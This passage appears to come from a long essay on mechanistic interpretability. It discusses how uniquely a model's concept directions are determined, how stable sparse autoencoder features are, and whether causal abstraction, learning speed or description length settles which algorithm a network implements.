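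A commenter on the dialogue proposes looking at predictions instead. The response to the cow is a mistake if it leads the system to predict, say, that a torch will reveal a horse. If the system gives even odds to brown fur and black-and-white patches, "horse, or cow at night" may accurately describe what the state means. We can test this proposal without knowing the network's history, which is an advantage. But it leaves part of the problem unsolved, because a prediction can be wrong only if it already has a meaning, and we still need to explain what gives it that meaning. A language model's next-token predictions have a clear standard, since we can compare them with the actual text. But a model that correctly predicts a character's false statement has made no error by that standard.

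Jerry Fodor's own solution was that mistakes depend on correct uses, but not the other way round. Cows at night activate the "horse" state only because horses do, whereas horses would activate it even if cows didn't. With a network, we could try to test this by editing the weights so that horses no longer activate the direction, then checking whether cows still do. But many different edits would stop horses from activating it, and cows might still activate it after some of those edits but not others.

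For most claims about trained networks, a standard based on a task seems the most workable, as long as researchers specify the task. The task is obvious for an image classifier trained to recognise horses, but much less so for a "truth" direction in a language model, because the model can correctly predict a false sentence without misrepresenting anything.

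## How far a concept's direction is unique

A direction that passes every test for representing a concept may be only one of many that would. We therefore need to know which changes to a direction preserve what it represents. Similarly, lengths are still lengths after converting them from metres to feet, but not after squaring them. For the final hidden state of a language model, we can determine exactly which changes are allowed.

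### Rewriting the output layer

A language model stores an output vector for every token in its vocabulary. It scores each token by the dot product of this vector with the final hidden state, which means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) ÷ Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

Here f(x) is the hidden state for the text x, g(y) is the output vector for the token y, and the sum runs over all tokens y′.

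Suppose we multiply every hidden state by an invertible matrix A, and every output vector by A⁻ᵀ, the transpose of A's inverse. No score changes, because

(A f)·(A⁻ᵀ g) = fᵀ Aᵀ A⁻ᵀ g = f·g

Every probability therefore stays the same too. The training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it has the same value for every version, as Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

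Take a model with two-dimensional hidden states and a vocabulary of four words: "king", "queen" and their French equivalents, "roi" and "reine". The first coordinate stands for "female" and the second for "French". Let A = [[1,1],[0,1]], which turns a hidden state (a, b) into (a + b, b) and an output vector (c, d) into (c, d − c):

| | Original model | Rewritten model | Score in both |
|---|---|---|---|
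| Hidden state | (2, 3) | (5, 3) | – |
| "king" | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "queen" | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 2 |
| "roi" | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 3 |
| "reine" | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 5 |

In the original model, we make the output more feminine by moving the hidden state along (1, 0), and more French by moving it along (0, 1). In the rewritten model, these directions become (1, 0) and (1, 1). The cosine of the angle between them, a common measure of how similar two concepts are, rises from 0 to 0.71. Although each word has the same probability in both models, someone comparing the directions might conclude that the original model keeps gender and language separate while the rewritten one mixes them.

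The directions for reading a concept change differently. We read "female" along (1, 0) in the original model and along (1, −1) in the rewritten one, where (5, 3)·(1, −1) = 2, as before. We read "French" along (0, 1) in both. A linear probe therefore makes the same predictions in both models if we transform it correctly. But in the rewritten model, the direction for reading "female" is no longer the direction for changing it. Moving the hidden state by (1, −1) would raise the reading for "female" by 2 and lower the reading for "French" by 1.

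So the choice of version doesn't affect what a linear probe can predict, how the output changes when we add the corresponding vector, or whether two directions are parallel. It does affect angles, lengths and distances. It also affects the result of the common method of removing a concept by setting the hidden state's component along its direction to zero. In the original model, removing the component along (0, 1) from (2, 3) leaves (2, 0), which gives a reading of 0 for "French". In the rewritten model, removing the component along (1, 1) from (5, 3) leaves (1, −1), which gives a reading of −1.

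The angle between two concepts' directions can be measured in a particular network's activations, but it isn't determined by the function the network computes. This doesn't matter to someone building a monitor for one model, but it does matter to someone who claims that any model with this behaviour must keep gender and language separate. Angles may also reflect how training went. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) mentions an argument by Simon Kornblith and colleagues that comparisons between networks should ignore rotations and reflections but not other linear maps, partly because only rotations and reflections leave the course of gradient descent unchanged.

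### Choosing angles that respect concepts

The dot product is only one of many inner products, which are rules for computing lengths and angles. Park and colleagues look for a better one. They call two concepts causally separable if we can vary each freely without changing the other. Gender and language are separable, as the four words show, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because we cannot make both changes to the same word. They call an inner product causal if it puts every pair of causally separable concepts at right angles.

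With enough separable concepts, a causal inner product matches the direction for reading each concept with the direction for changing it, so in suitable coordinates each concept has a single direction for both.

To find such an inner product directly, we would need the directions of a great many concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, its value for one concept is independent of its value for any separable concept. This leads them to the formula

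⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ v

where u and v are differences between output vectors, and Cov(g) is the covariance matrix of all the output vectors, which records how their coordinates vary together. In the rewritten model, Cov(g)⁻¹ is [[8,4],[4,4]]. The difference between "queen" and "king" is (1, −1), and the difference between "roi" and "king" is (0, 1). Their ordinary cosine is −0.71, but by the formula their inner product is 0, as it is in the original model. This always works, because rewriting the model changes the covariance matrix in a way that exactly compensates for the change in the vectors.

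These angles therefore depend only on the model's function, but so do other possible angles. Requiring right angles leaves one number free for each dimension of the hidden state. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and set them all to 1. Weighting each word by how often people use it would give different angles that also stay the same when the model is rewritten. Park and colleagues avoid this weighting because French text might, for example, be disproportionately about men.

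The independence assumption can also fail. If we add another feminine French word to the vocabulary, with the same output vector as "reine", gender and language are still separable, but the formula now gives a cosine of −0.17. Since the formula doesn't use concept labels, we can test the assumption by checking whether it puts concepts known to be separable at right angles. Park and colleagues report evidence from the language model LLaMA-2 that the formula does this.

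### Models with the same outputs

Linear rewriting preserves the probabilities. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves that nonlinear changes, such as bending the space of hidden states, cannot preserve them under what it calls a diversity condition. This condition requires that neither the hidden states nor the differences between output vectors lie entirely within a smaller subspace.

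The proof is short. We choose a reference token y₀ and compare every other token with it:

log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀))

If a second model, with hidden states f′ and output vectors g′, gives the same probabilities, the right-hand side must be the same for both models. We now choose as many tokens as the hidden state has dimensions, so that their differences from y₀ span the space. These differences form the columns of a matrix L, and the second model's differences form L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and therefore

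f(x) = L⁻ᵀ L′ᵀ f′(x)

The same matrix connects the two models' hidden states for every text, however much their earlier layers differ. This is a uniqueness theorem in the sense of measurement theory, with invertible linear maps as the admissible transformations. The diversity condition is probably easy to meet in practice, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and its hidden states have far fewer dimensions.

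*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops this condition and allows models with different numbers of dimensions. A linear map then connects only the parts of the hidden states that affect the scores, and the rest can differ in any way. For example, a model with a neuron that encodes gender but doesn't affect the scores can have the same outputs as a model whose corresponding neuron stores nothing about gender.

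They also prove that certain linear properties hold either in every model with a given output distribution or in none. One such property is that the difference between the output vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference for "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part of the vectors that affects the scores, the differences are parallel exactly when the log probability ratio of the first two words is proportional to that of the other two across all texts. The output distribution therefore determines whether the differences are parallel, but not the angle between two concepts.

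### Models with nearly the same outputs

Two separately trained models never have exactly the same outputs. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is closely related to the loss that training minimises. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even though no linear map brings their hidden states close together.

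Nielsen and colleagues construct a classifier whose hidden states form one cluster per class, arranged around a circle, with each class's output vector pointing at its cluster. A second classifier has the same clusters in a different order. Both choose the right class and disagree only about which wrong classes are the next most likely. Lengthening the output vectors shrinks the probabilities of all the wrong classes towards zero, so this disagreement adds less to the KL divergence between the classifiers' outputs. When the length increased from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but a measure of linear similarity that runs from 0 to 1 never rose above 0.001.

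Image classifiers with two-dimensional hidden states showed a similar pattern. In one, the cluster for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships, and in another, between those for automobiles and horses. The two classifiers had almost the same test loss but a linear similarity of only 0.55. This shows that reordering can happen in trained networks, but it doesn't test the theorem itself, because the KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1, which is not small.

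Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, use a different measure of closeness, the mean squared difference between two models' scores before softmax, with each model's scores shifted to average zero for each input. If this difference is small enough, the models' hidden states must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence guarantees a small difference in scores only if no probability falls below some minimum τ, and then only up to a factor of 4·(log τ)²/τ. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

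They tested the practical consequences by training student networks to imitate a teacher that classified pictures of birds. The teacher had also learned to make an attribute of each bird, such as the colour of its crest, readable by a linear probe:

| Network | Accuracy on class | Accuracy of linear probe on attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Student that minimised KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 |
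| Student that minimised absolute score differences | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Student that minimised squared score differences | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Guessing the attribute would give 0.03. The first student classified birds as well as the teacher but lost almost all of the linearly readable attribute. This is strong evidence that similar accuracy doesn't imply similar representations. It is weaker evidence about KL divergence, because the students that minimised score differences also had a smaller KL divergence from the teacher than the student that minimised it directly. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet repeated the experiment with language models.

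### Probes that don't depend on the coordinates

If a model's function determines its hidden states only up to a linear map, a claim that some kind of probe can read a concept should not depend on which version of those states we have. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) ask which families of probes meet this requirement. They also allow shifts of the hidden state, which a model can cancel by adjusting constants in its output layer. Whenever the coordinates change in one of these ways, every probe in the family must have a counterpart in the same family that gives the same predictions in the new coordinates.

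The result applies to families of continuous functions that have a fixed, finite number of adjustable coefficients, and in which adding two probes or multiplying one by a number gives another probe in the family. The only such families that meet the requirement are the polynomials up to some degree, apart from the family that contains only zero. Linear probes have degree 1. Quadratic probes, which also use products of two coordinates, have degree 2 and can read concepts that linear probes can't. In one test, the concept was whether two hidden variables, each +1 or −1, were equal. Linear probes were right half the time, and quadratic probes were always right.

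Probes limited to a few chosen neurons, or a few products of neurons, fail the requirement because a change of coordinates can spread the same information over all the neurons or products. Ordinary neural-network probes meet it because their first layer can absorb any change of coordinates. The theorem still doesn't cover them, since adding two of them gives a wider network. Even a linear probe can give different results after a change of coordinates if we retrain it with a penalty on large weights.

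The degree of a polynomial is a measure of complexity that, unlike a count of neurons, doesn't depend on the coordinates. But the theorem doesn't determine which degree to allow.

Lee and Kondor also describe the probe-visible quotient, the part of a hidden state that a set of linear probes can detect. To form it, we ignore every direction that affects none of the probes. For example, if the hidden state has three coordinates and the probes read only the first two, the states (2, 3, 0) and (2, 3, 7) give the same readings, so we treat them as one. If two models' probes can express exactly the same concepts over all inputs, a unique linear map takes each input's state in one model's quotient to its state in the other's. The rest of their hidden states can be completely different.

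They used this idea to transfer probes from the language model Qwen-2.5-7B to Mistral-7B. They ran both models on the same unlabelled texts and fitted a linear map between the quotients. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the transferred probes scored 0.97 for sentiment and 0.93 for toxicity, but only 0.67 for attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. All three probes had scored about 0.97 in Qwen. Some concepts therefore seem to have nearly the same linear form in both models, although this is not guaranteed for models whose outputs differ.

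### Symmetries of the weights

These theorems concern the last layer, where we can apply any invertible linear map to the activations without changing the network's output, as long as we adjust the output vectors to match. Earlier layers usually allow less freedom. We can swap two neurons in a layer if we also swap their connections. We can double a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and constant term if we halve its outgoing weights. In an attention head, which compares vectors called queries and keys by their dot product, we can multiply the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose. But we generally can't rotate the activations of a ReLU layer, because ReLU applies to each neuron separately and the rotated activations would no longer be the outputs of ReLU neurons.

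A claim about a single ReLU neuron therefore still holds after these changes, though the neuron's number and scale may differ. But two networks can compute the same function without being related in any of these ways. For instance, one may contain redundant neurons or reach the same answers by different steps. Lee and Kondor suggest that the symmetries of middle layers may be weaker, richer or only approximate, and leave studying them to future work.

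### Dictionaries from sparse autoencoders

Researchers often want a full list of the directions that a network uses, without naming the concepts first. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, which rebuilds each hidden state from a few features in its dictionary, each scaled by an activation. If hidden states are sums of a few directions from a fixed list, most other lists would need more directions per state, so sparsity could identify the right list.

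The features that a sparse autoencoder finds depend on the random numbers that its training starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. Only 30 per cent of the features appeared under different seeds. They concluded that the set of features an autoencoder learns is a useful way to decompose hidden states, not a complete list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

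In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature found by one autoencoder reappears in others. They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the same layer of GPT-2, and counted two features as a match if the cosine between them was at least 0.7, an angle of up to about 45 degrees. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them. Longer training reduced the share of unstable features, which levelled off at about 8 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the models and dictionary sizes differ.

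Removing the unstable features increased the model's prediction error less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they spanned similar subspaces from one autoencoder to the next. An artificial example suggests why. Gerasimov and colleagues generated 32-dimensional vectors from 100 known directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. They also recovered the plane, but represented it with different directions each time, and a typical feature there reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In such cases, the evidence supports a claim about the plane but not about any one direction in it. Gerasimov and colleagues stress that this may not explain every unstable feature in real models.

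The design of the autoencoder also affects stability. The main experiments kept only the 64 largest activations for each hidden state. With an older design that penalises activations instead, 81 per cent of features were stable and 0.3 per cent unstable, but the reconstructions were less accurate. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Patrick Leask and colleagues, who found that features also change with dictionary size and argued that they are not canonical units. So even a feature that reappears under every seed may be unique only for a given design and size.

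Stability is still informative. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few features were stable, but automatically written explanations of the features could still score well. A feature's reappearance is therefore much stronger evidence than a plausible description of it.

### A test with known concepts

A feature that reappears doesn't necessarily match a concept we care about. To test whether features match known concepts, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and topic were known, in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They could make two properties, such as positive sentiment and a science topic, occur together more often. They compared linear probes with several kinds of sparse autoencoder on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

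The probes identified the concepts better than the autoencoders did until the correlation between two concepts reached about 0.9. This was expected, since the probes had labels to learn from. Most autoencoder features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many features, so we can't call any single feature *the* direction for that concept. A probe generally needed about ten of these features to do as well as it could.

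Mueller and colleagues then took the feature that best tracked each concept and increased its activation. This usually strengthened the intended concept, but it also changed others. They divided the effect on the intended concept by the total effect on all the values of the other concepts, and the ratio averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the type of autoencoder. These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because the total covers at least seven other values, such as "past tense" and "science", and each side effect could be fairly small.

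When Mueller and colleagues changed two features together, the result was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, so the side effects didn't come from interactions between features. Each feature affected several concepts by itself, even if it responded to only one. Similarly, in the rewritten four-word model, (1, −1) is the right direction for reading "female", but moving the hidden state along it also makes the output less French. An autoencoder could avoid this problem because it learns separate vectors for reading a feature and for adding it back. But its training rewards only accurate, sparse reconstruction, which doesn't require the added vector to leave other concepts unchanged.

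## Generalization, learning and simplicity as further conditions

When several mappings pass the same tests, we need a further reason to prefer one of them. The circuit with E1 and E2 is a good case for trying out such reasons. Geiger and colleagues present it as a doubtful implementation of the two-step gate circuit for hierarchical equality. E1 compares the first pair but affects nothing, because the output copies E2, which computes the whole answer directly from the four inputs.

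We translate this direct circuit into the two-step one by reading B1 as E1 and B2 as XNOR(E1, E2). On the input (1, 1, 0, 0), all four variables are 1. To set B1 to 0 and leave B2 at 1, we have to set both E1 and E2 to 0. The output then changes from 1 to 0, as it would in the two-step circuit. But changing only E2 would have given the same output.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Geiger and colleagues trace our reluctance to call this implementation to our standards for good explanations. Their argument has roughly these premises:

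1. A network implements an algorithm if some mapping lets us control the network exactly as the algorithm describes.
2. A good explanation should also help us predict what the network will do on new inputs and after further training, because we observe only a small sample of its behaviour and tasks often have vague boundaries.
3. A mapping can give us control over the cases we know without helping us predict any others.

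A claim about implementation can be true and still explain very little. In their example, a child solves the hierarchical equality task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. If the child has learned the general algorithm, the child should also solve the task with arrows that point up or down, which only requires treating the arrows as new values of A3 and A4. If the child fails, B2 represented, at best, sameness within a limited domain.

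Premise 3 is clearly true of the maps in the theorem about unrestricted alignment maps. Every new input creates new mixtures of base and source, and someone has to choose a hidden state for each. It is less obvious which mappings do help with prediction. Geiger and colleagues expect them to be the ones that use the network's own encoding, which is part of the case for linear maps.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Their five tasks included the sentences about who receives a gift, questions about whether a price lies between two bounds, and questions about which country a city is in. For each task, they took an algorithm from earlier research and used distributed alignment search to locate its variables in the model, using ordinary prompts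 that the model answered correctly. They then altered the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter and tried to predict which ones the model would answer incorrectly.

Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, copies the value of the algorithm's variable from the model's run on an altered prompt into many ordinary runs. For the sentences about gifts, this variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. If the model answers the altered prompt with the second name, and then gives the second name in the ordinary runs too, its answer to the altered prompt probably came from the usual mechanism and is more likely to be right. The score is the share of ordinary runs that agree with the answer to the altered prompt.

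The table compares this with two other predictors, the model's confidence in its answer and a probe trained on the last token's hidden state to recognise wrong answers. Each number is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing would give 0.5. Where Huang and colleagues tried several versions of a method, the table gives the best result.

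| Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| names in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | over 0.99 |
| different currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| extra, misleading option in a multiple-choice question | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| rewording of a question the model should refuse | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

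Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten altered settings and improved the average score by 13.84 per cent over earlier methods. The improvement was largest on tasks whose algorithms researchers understood well. Its score also stayed steady as the prompts became more unusual. When all the example cities in the prompt were in Vietnam, the model was 89 per cent accurate, and confidence and simulation both scored 0.93. With cities in Suriname, the model's accuracy fell to 72 per cent and confidence's score fell to 0.74, while simulation still scored 0.93.

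A better fit, measured by interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), generally meant better predictions of wrong answers until IIA was close to 1. Some variables in early layers had very high IIA but still predicted poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest that if two locations for a variable have similar IIA, we should prefer the one that predicts better.

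This is good evidence that a linear map fitted to familiar prompts can remain useful on unfamiliar ones. It is weaker evidence about which algorithm a model implements, because Huang and colleagues tested only one algorithm per task. We don't know whether a different algorithm would have predicted equally well. In the price task, the model may not follow the algorithm attributed to it exactly. If the price is below the lower bound, the model seems to answer "no" without checking the upper bound. An algorithm that is only roughly right can therefore be enough for good predictions.

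The direct circuit agrees with the two-step circuit on all sixteen inputs, so we would have to widen the task to find inputs that distinguish them. Suppose both circuits could also receive arrows, and misjudged whether the arrows in the first pair match. In the two-step circuit, an error in B1 always changes the answer. In the direct circuit, E1 can be wrong while E2 is right, so someone who attributed the two-step algorithm to it would predict mistakes that never happen. Whether E2 would be right about arrows depends on how its gate works. If the gate stores an answer for each of the sixteen inputs, it has none for arrows. If it makes two comparisons internally, a more detailed description of the gate would show them, and the direct circuit would also be a two-step circuit.

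The definition of implementation should not require generalization. A device with only sixteen possible inputs still gets from input to output in some way, even though there are no new inputs to test it on. The range of inputs should instead be part of the claim. "The network compares pairs of shapes" and "the network compares pairs of anything" are different claims, and a failure with arrows refutes only the second.

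### How quickly a network learns other tasks

Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, proposes that which algorithm a network implements depends on how fast the network can learn to compute other functions. This definition doesn't require a mapping from the algorithm's steps to parts of the network. Researchers have rarely found such mappings, and Morrison suspects that most networks don't have them. Inputs and outputs alone can't identify the algorithm either, because too many algorithms give the same answers.

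Take a network that has learned to output 2x + 2. It might double the input and then add 2, or add 1 and then double the result. We now retrain it on 4x + 2 and, separately, on 4x + 4:

| Original algorithm | Changes needed for 4x + 2 | Changes needed for 4x + 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2·x + 2 | one, to 4·x + 2 | two, to 4·x + 4 |
| 2·(x + 1) | two, to 4·(x + 0.5) | one, to 4·(x + 1) |

Learning 4x + 2 faster is evidence that the network uses the first algorithm, and learning 4x + 4 faster is evidence that it uses the second. A network that had memorised its answers would have to change each one separately, so neither task should be easier than the other.

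Causal abstraction can't easily separate these two algorithms. The first computes V = 2x and then adds 2, while the second computes x + 1 and then doubles it. Since x + 1 equals V/2 + 1, we can convert one intermediate variable to the other, much like Celsius to Fahrenheit, as long as we adjust the next step to match. The algorithms differ only if we also treat the multiplier as a variable. Setting it to 4 gives 4x + 2 in the first and 4x + 4 in the second. In a network, the multiplier depends on the weights, so Morrison's test concerns how the weights change, whereas interchange interventions change only activations.

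Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters, in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, trained 100 small networks on 2x + 2 and then retrained each one on six pairs of new tasks. They attributed an algorithm to a network if it learned the task that suits that algorithm faster in at least five of the six pairs. By this rule, 13 networks used 2·x + 2, 54 used 2·(x + 1), and 33 used neither. If each comparison were a coin flip, only about 22 networks would be attributed an algorithm, and they calculate that the chance of reaching 67 is below one in ten trillion. But the six pairs are very alike (the second is 8x + 2 and 8x + 8), so a network that learns one kind of task faster in the first pair will probably do so in the others. The result shows that the networks are consistently faster at one kind of task or the other, which could have a cause other than the algorithm.

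They also trained networks to classify images by a rule that put four shapes into two groups. A network could have one joint detector for both shapes in a group, or a separate detector for each. A network with separate detectors should learn a new grouping faster. Of 60 networks trained on flat shapes, the method attributed joint detectors to 29 and separate detectors to 24. For three-dimensional shapes, the numbers were 20 and 36.

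Standard comparisons of activations and weights hardly revealed these differences, and probes didn't either. Morrison and colleagues admit that this leaves a dilemma. If implementing an algorithm requires matching parts, nothing yet confirms that learning speed identifies the right algorithm. If learning speed is the standard, a network can implement an algorithm without any matching parts. The team didn't try interchange interventions, which might show whether two shapes share a detector.

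One objection is that learning speed depends on the training method as well as the network. Morrison and colleagues show this with a hand-built network that multiplies its input by 2 and adds 2. With ordinary gradient descent, it learned 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4. When they added a penalty for differences between its weights, it learned 4x + 4 faster, presumably because the multiplier and the constant could stay equal. By Morrison's definition, the same network with the same weights implements one algorithm under the first training method and another under the second. Morrison accepts this consequence and argues that it is less objectionable than it seems.

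Learning speed can also depend on parts of the network that don't currently affect its output. Suppose a network computes 2x + 2, and we add a unit with the value x + 1 and an outgoing weight of 0. The output stays the same, but the network can now reach 4x + 4 by raising that one weight to 2, because 2x + 2 + 2(x + 1) = 4x + 4. Without the extra unit, it would have to change both the multiplier and the constant. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015) enlarged networks in a similar way in *Net2Net*, making trained networks wider or deeper without changing the functions they computed, so that the larger networks would take less time to train.

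The idle E1 raises the same problem for the direct circuit. Suppose the new task is to answer "true" only if both pairs match. As a rough stand-in for learning speed, we can count how many entries have to change in the gates' tables of inputs and outputs:

| Circuit | Change | Entries changed |
|---|---|---|
| two-step | last gate becomes AND(B1, B2) | 1 |
| direct, last gate reads only E2 | E2's gate gets new answers | 4 |
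| direct, last gate can also read E1 | last gate becomes AND(E1, E2) | 1 |

In the second row, the direct circuit looks different from the two-step one, as most people would want. In the third row, a connection that does not affect the original task removes this difference. Other new tasks might restore it, so the result depends on which tasks we choose.

Learning speed therefore seems a poor way to define what a network is computing now. Morrison and colleagues note that their method can't be applied to a system that can't learn, yet a network with permanently fixed weights still uses some method to compute its answers. Their method is more useful for predicting the effects of further training, and those predictions matter for the explanations Geiger and colleagues want.

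### The length of the whole description

Another way to choose is to prefer the simplest account. If we count only the algorithm's length, contrived mappings cost nothing, so we should count everything we need to reproduce the network's behaviour:

total length = algorithm + mapping + list of exceptions

This is the idea behind the principle of minimum description length. It measures both simplicity and accuracy in bits, so we can weigh one against the other, which approximate abstraction gives us no way to do. For example, specifying one pair of objects out of 10,000 takes about 13 bits. If a network treats a pentagon followed by a hexagon as a match, we can list that pair as an exception to the gate circuit, which adds about 13 bits to the description. But building the case into the definition of B2 would add about the same amount, so the total length doesn't determine whether the network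 has made a mistake or followed an odd rule.

A simplicity condition can penalize contrived mappings heavily. With N inputs, the unrestricted map in the theorem must specify a choice for each of N × (N − 1) mixtures of base and source. At one bit per mixture, for "true" or "false", that takes 240 bits for sixteen inputs and 999,000 for a thousand. A rotation of a 16-neuron layer takes 120 numbers, or 1,200 bits at ten bits each, however many inputs there are. The rotation therefore takes more bits to describe than the unrestricted map when there are sixteen inputs, but far fewer when there are a thousand.

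However, this calculation assumes that we write the contrived map as a table. Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem's proof can be read as a recipe. For each mixture, we run the algorithm, then pick an unused hidden state from which the network gives the same answer. This recipe is short, so the contrived map is also short in a language that can express the recipe. To keep the penalty, we have to forbid descriptions of the mapping that run the algorithm or the network's later layers. Rotations would still be allowed because, although finding one uses the algorithm's predictions, we can then write it down as 120 numbers.

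This ban on running the algorithm to interpret hidden states is a better candidate for part of the definition of implementation than a requirement that the description be short. If we have to run the algorithm to find out what a hidden state means, we learn very little about the network from the match. A long description doesn't become false when someone finds a shorter one. Simplicity is still a reasonable guide to what a trained network does. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that people and neural networks both tend to learn compressed solutions, and that networks can replace memorised answers with general methods as they train.

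Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, combine compression with a requirement about the network's internals, which is stricter than matching its outputs. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that the activations it gives for each layer closely match the network's own over some set of inputs. They also argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its learned structures, because its success on new inputs would otherwise be a miracle. But that success supports at most the claim that the network has learned some real structure, not the claim that only one description of that structure is correct.

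Faithfulness alone is also too easy to achieve, because a complete record of the network's calculation matches every activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that this is rarely a good explanation. They expect the length of a good explanation to grow more slowly than the number of weights, and not to grow with the number of inputs, which rules out long lookup tables. Their definition also leaves open how to compare an algorithm's values with activations. In the direct circuit, B1 always equals E1, but B2 equals E2 only when the first pair matches, which is half the time. The two-step algorithm is therefore unfaithful if we compare values directly, but perfectly faithful if we translate them first.

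We should be able to use description length to judge whether the translation is worth including, but the result depends on the description language. Suppose we write every gate as a table of inputs and outputs. The direct circuit needs 22 entries: 4 for E1, 16 for E2 and 2 for the copy. The two-step algorithm needs 18: 12 for its three gates and 6 for the translation back to E1 and E2. The two-step algorithm plus translation is therefore a shorter description, even when the circuit being described is the direct one.

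Now suppose the language has one symbol each for XNOR, copying and "an even number of inputs are 1", which is what E2 computes. The direct circuit takes three symbols, and the two-step algorithm with its translation takes five. The lengths of the shortest descriptions of the same thing in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That amount may be negligible compared with the length of a large network's description, but it can easily exceed the difference in length between the descriptions of two small circuits.
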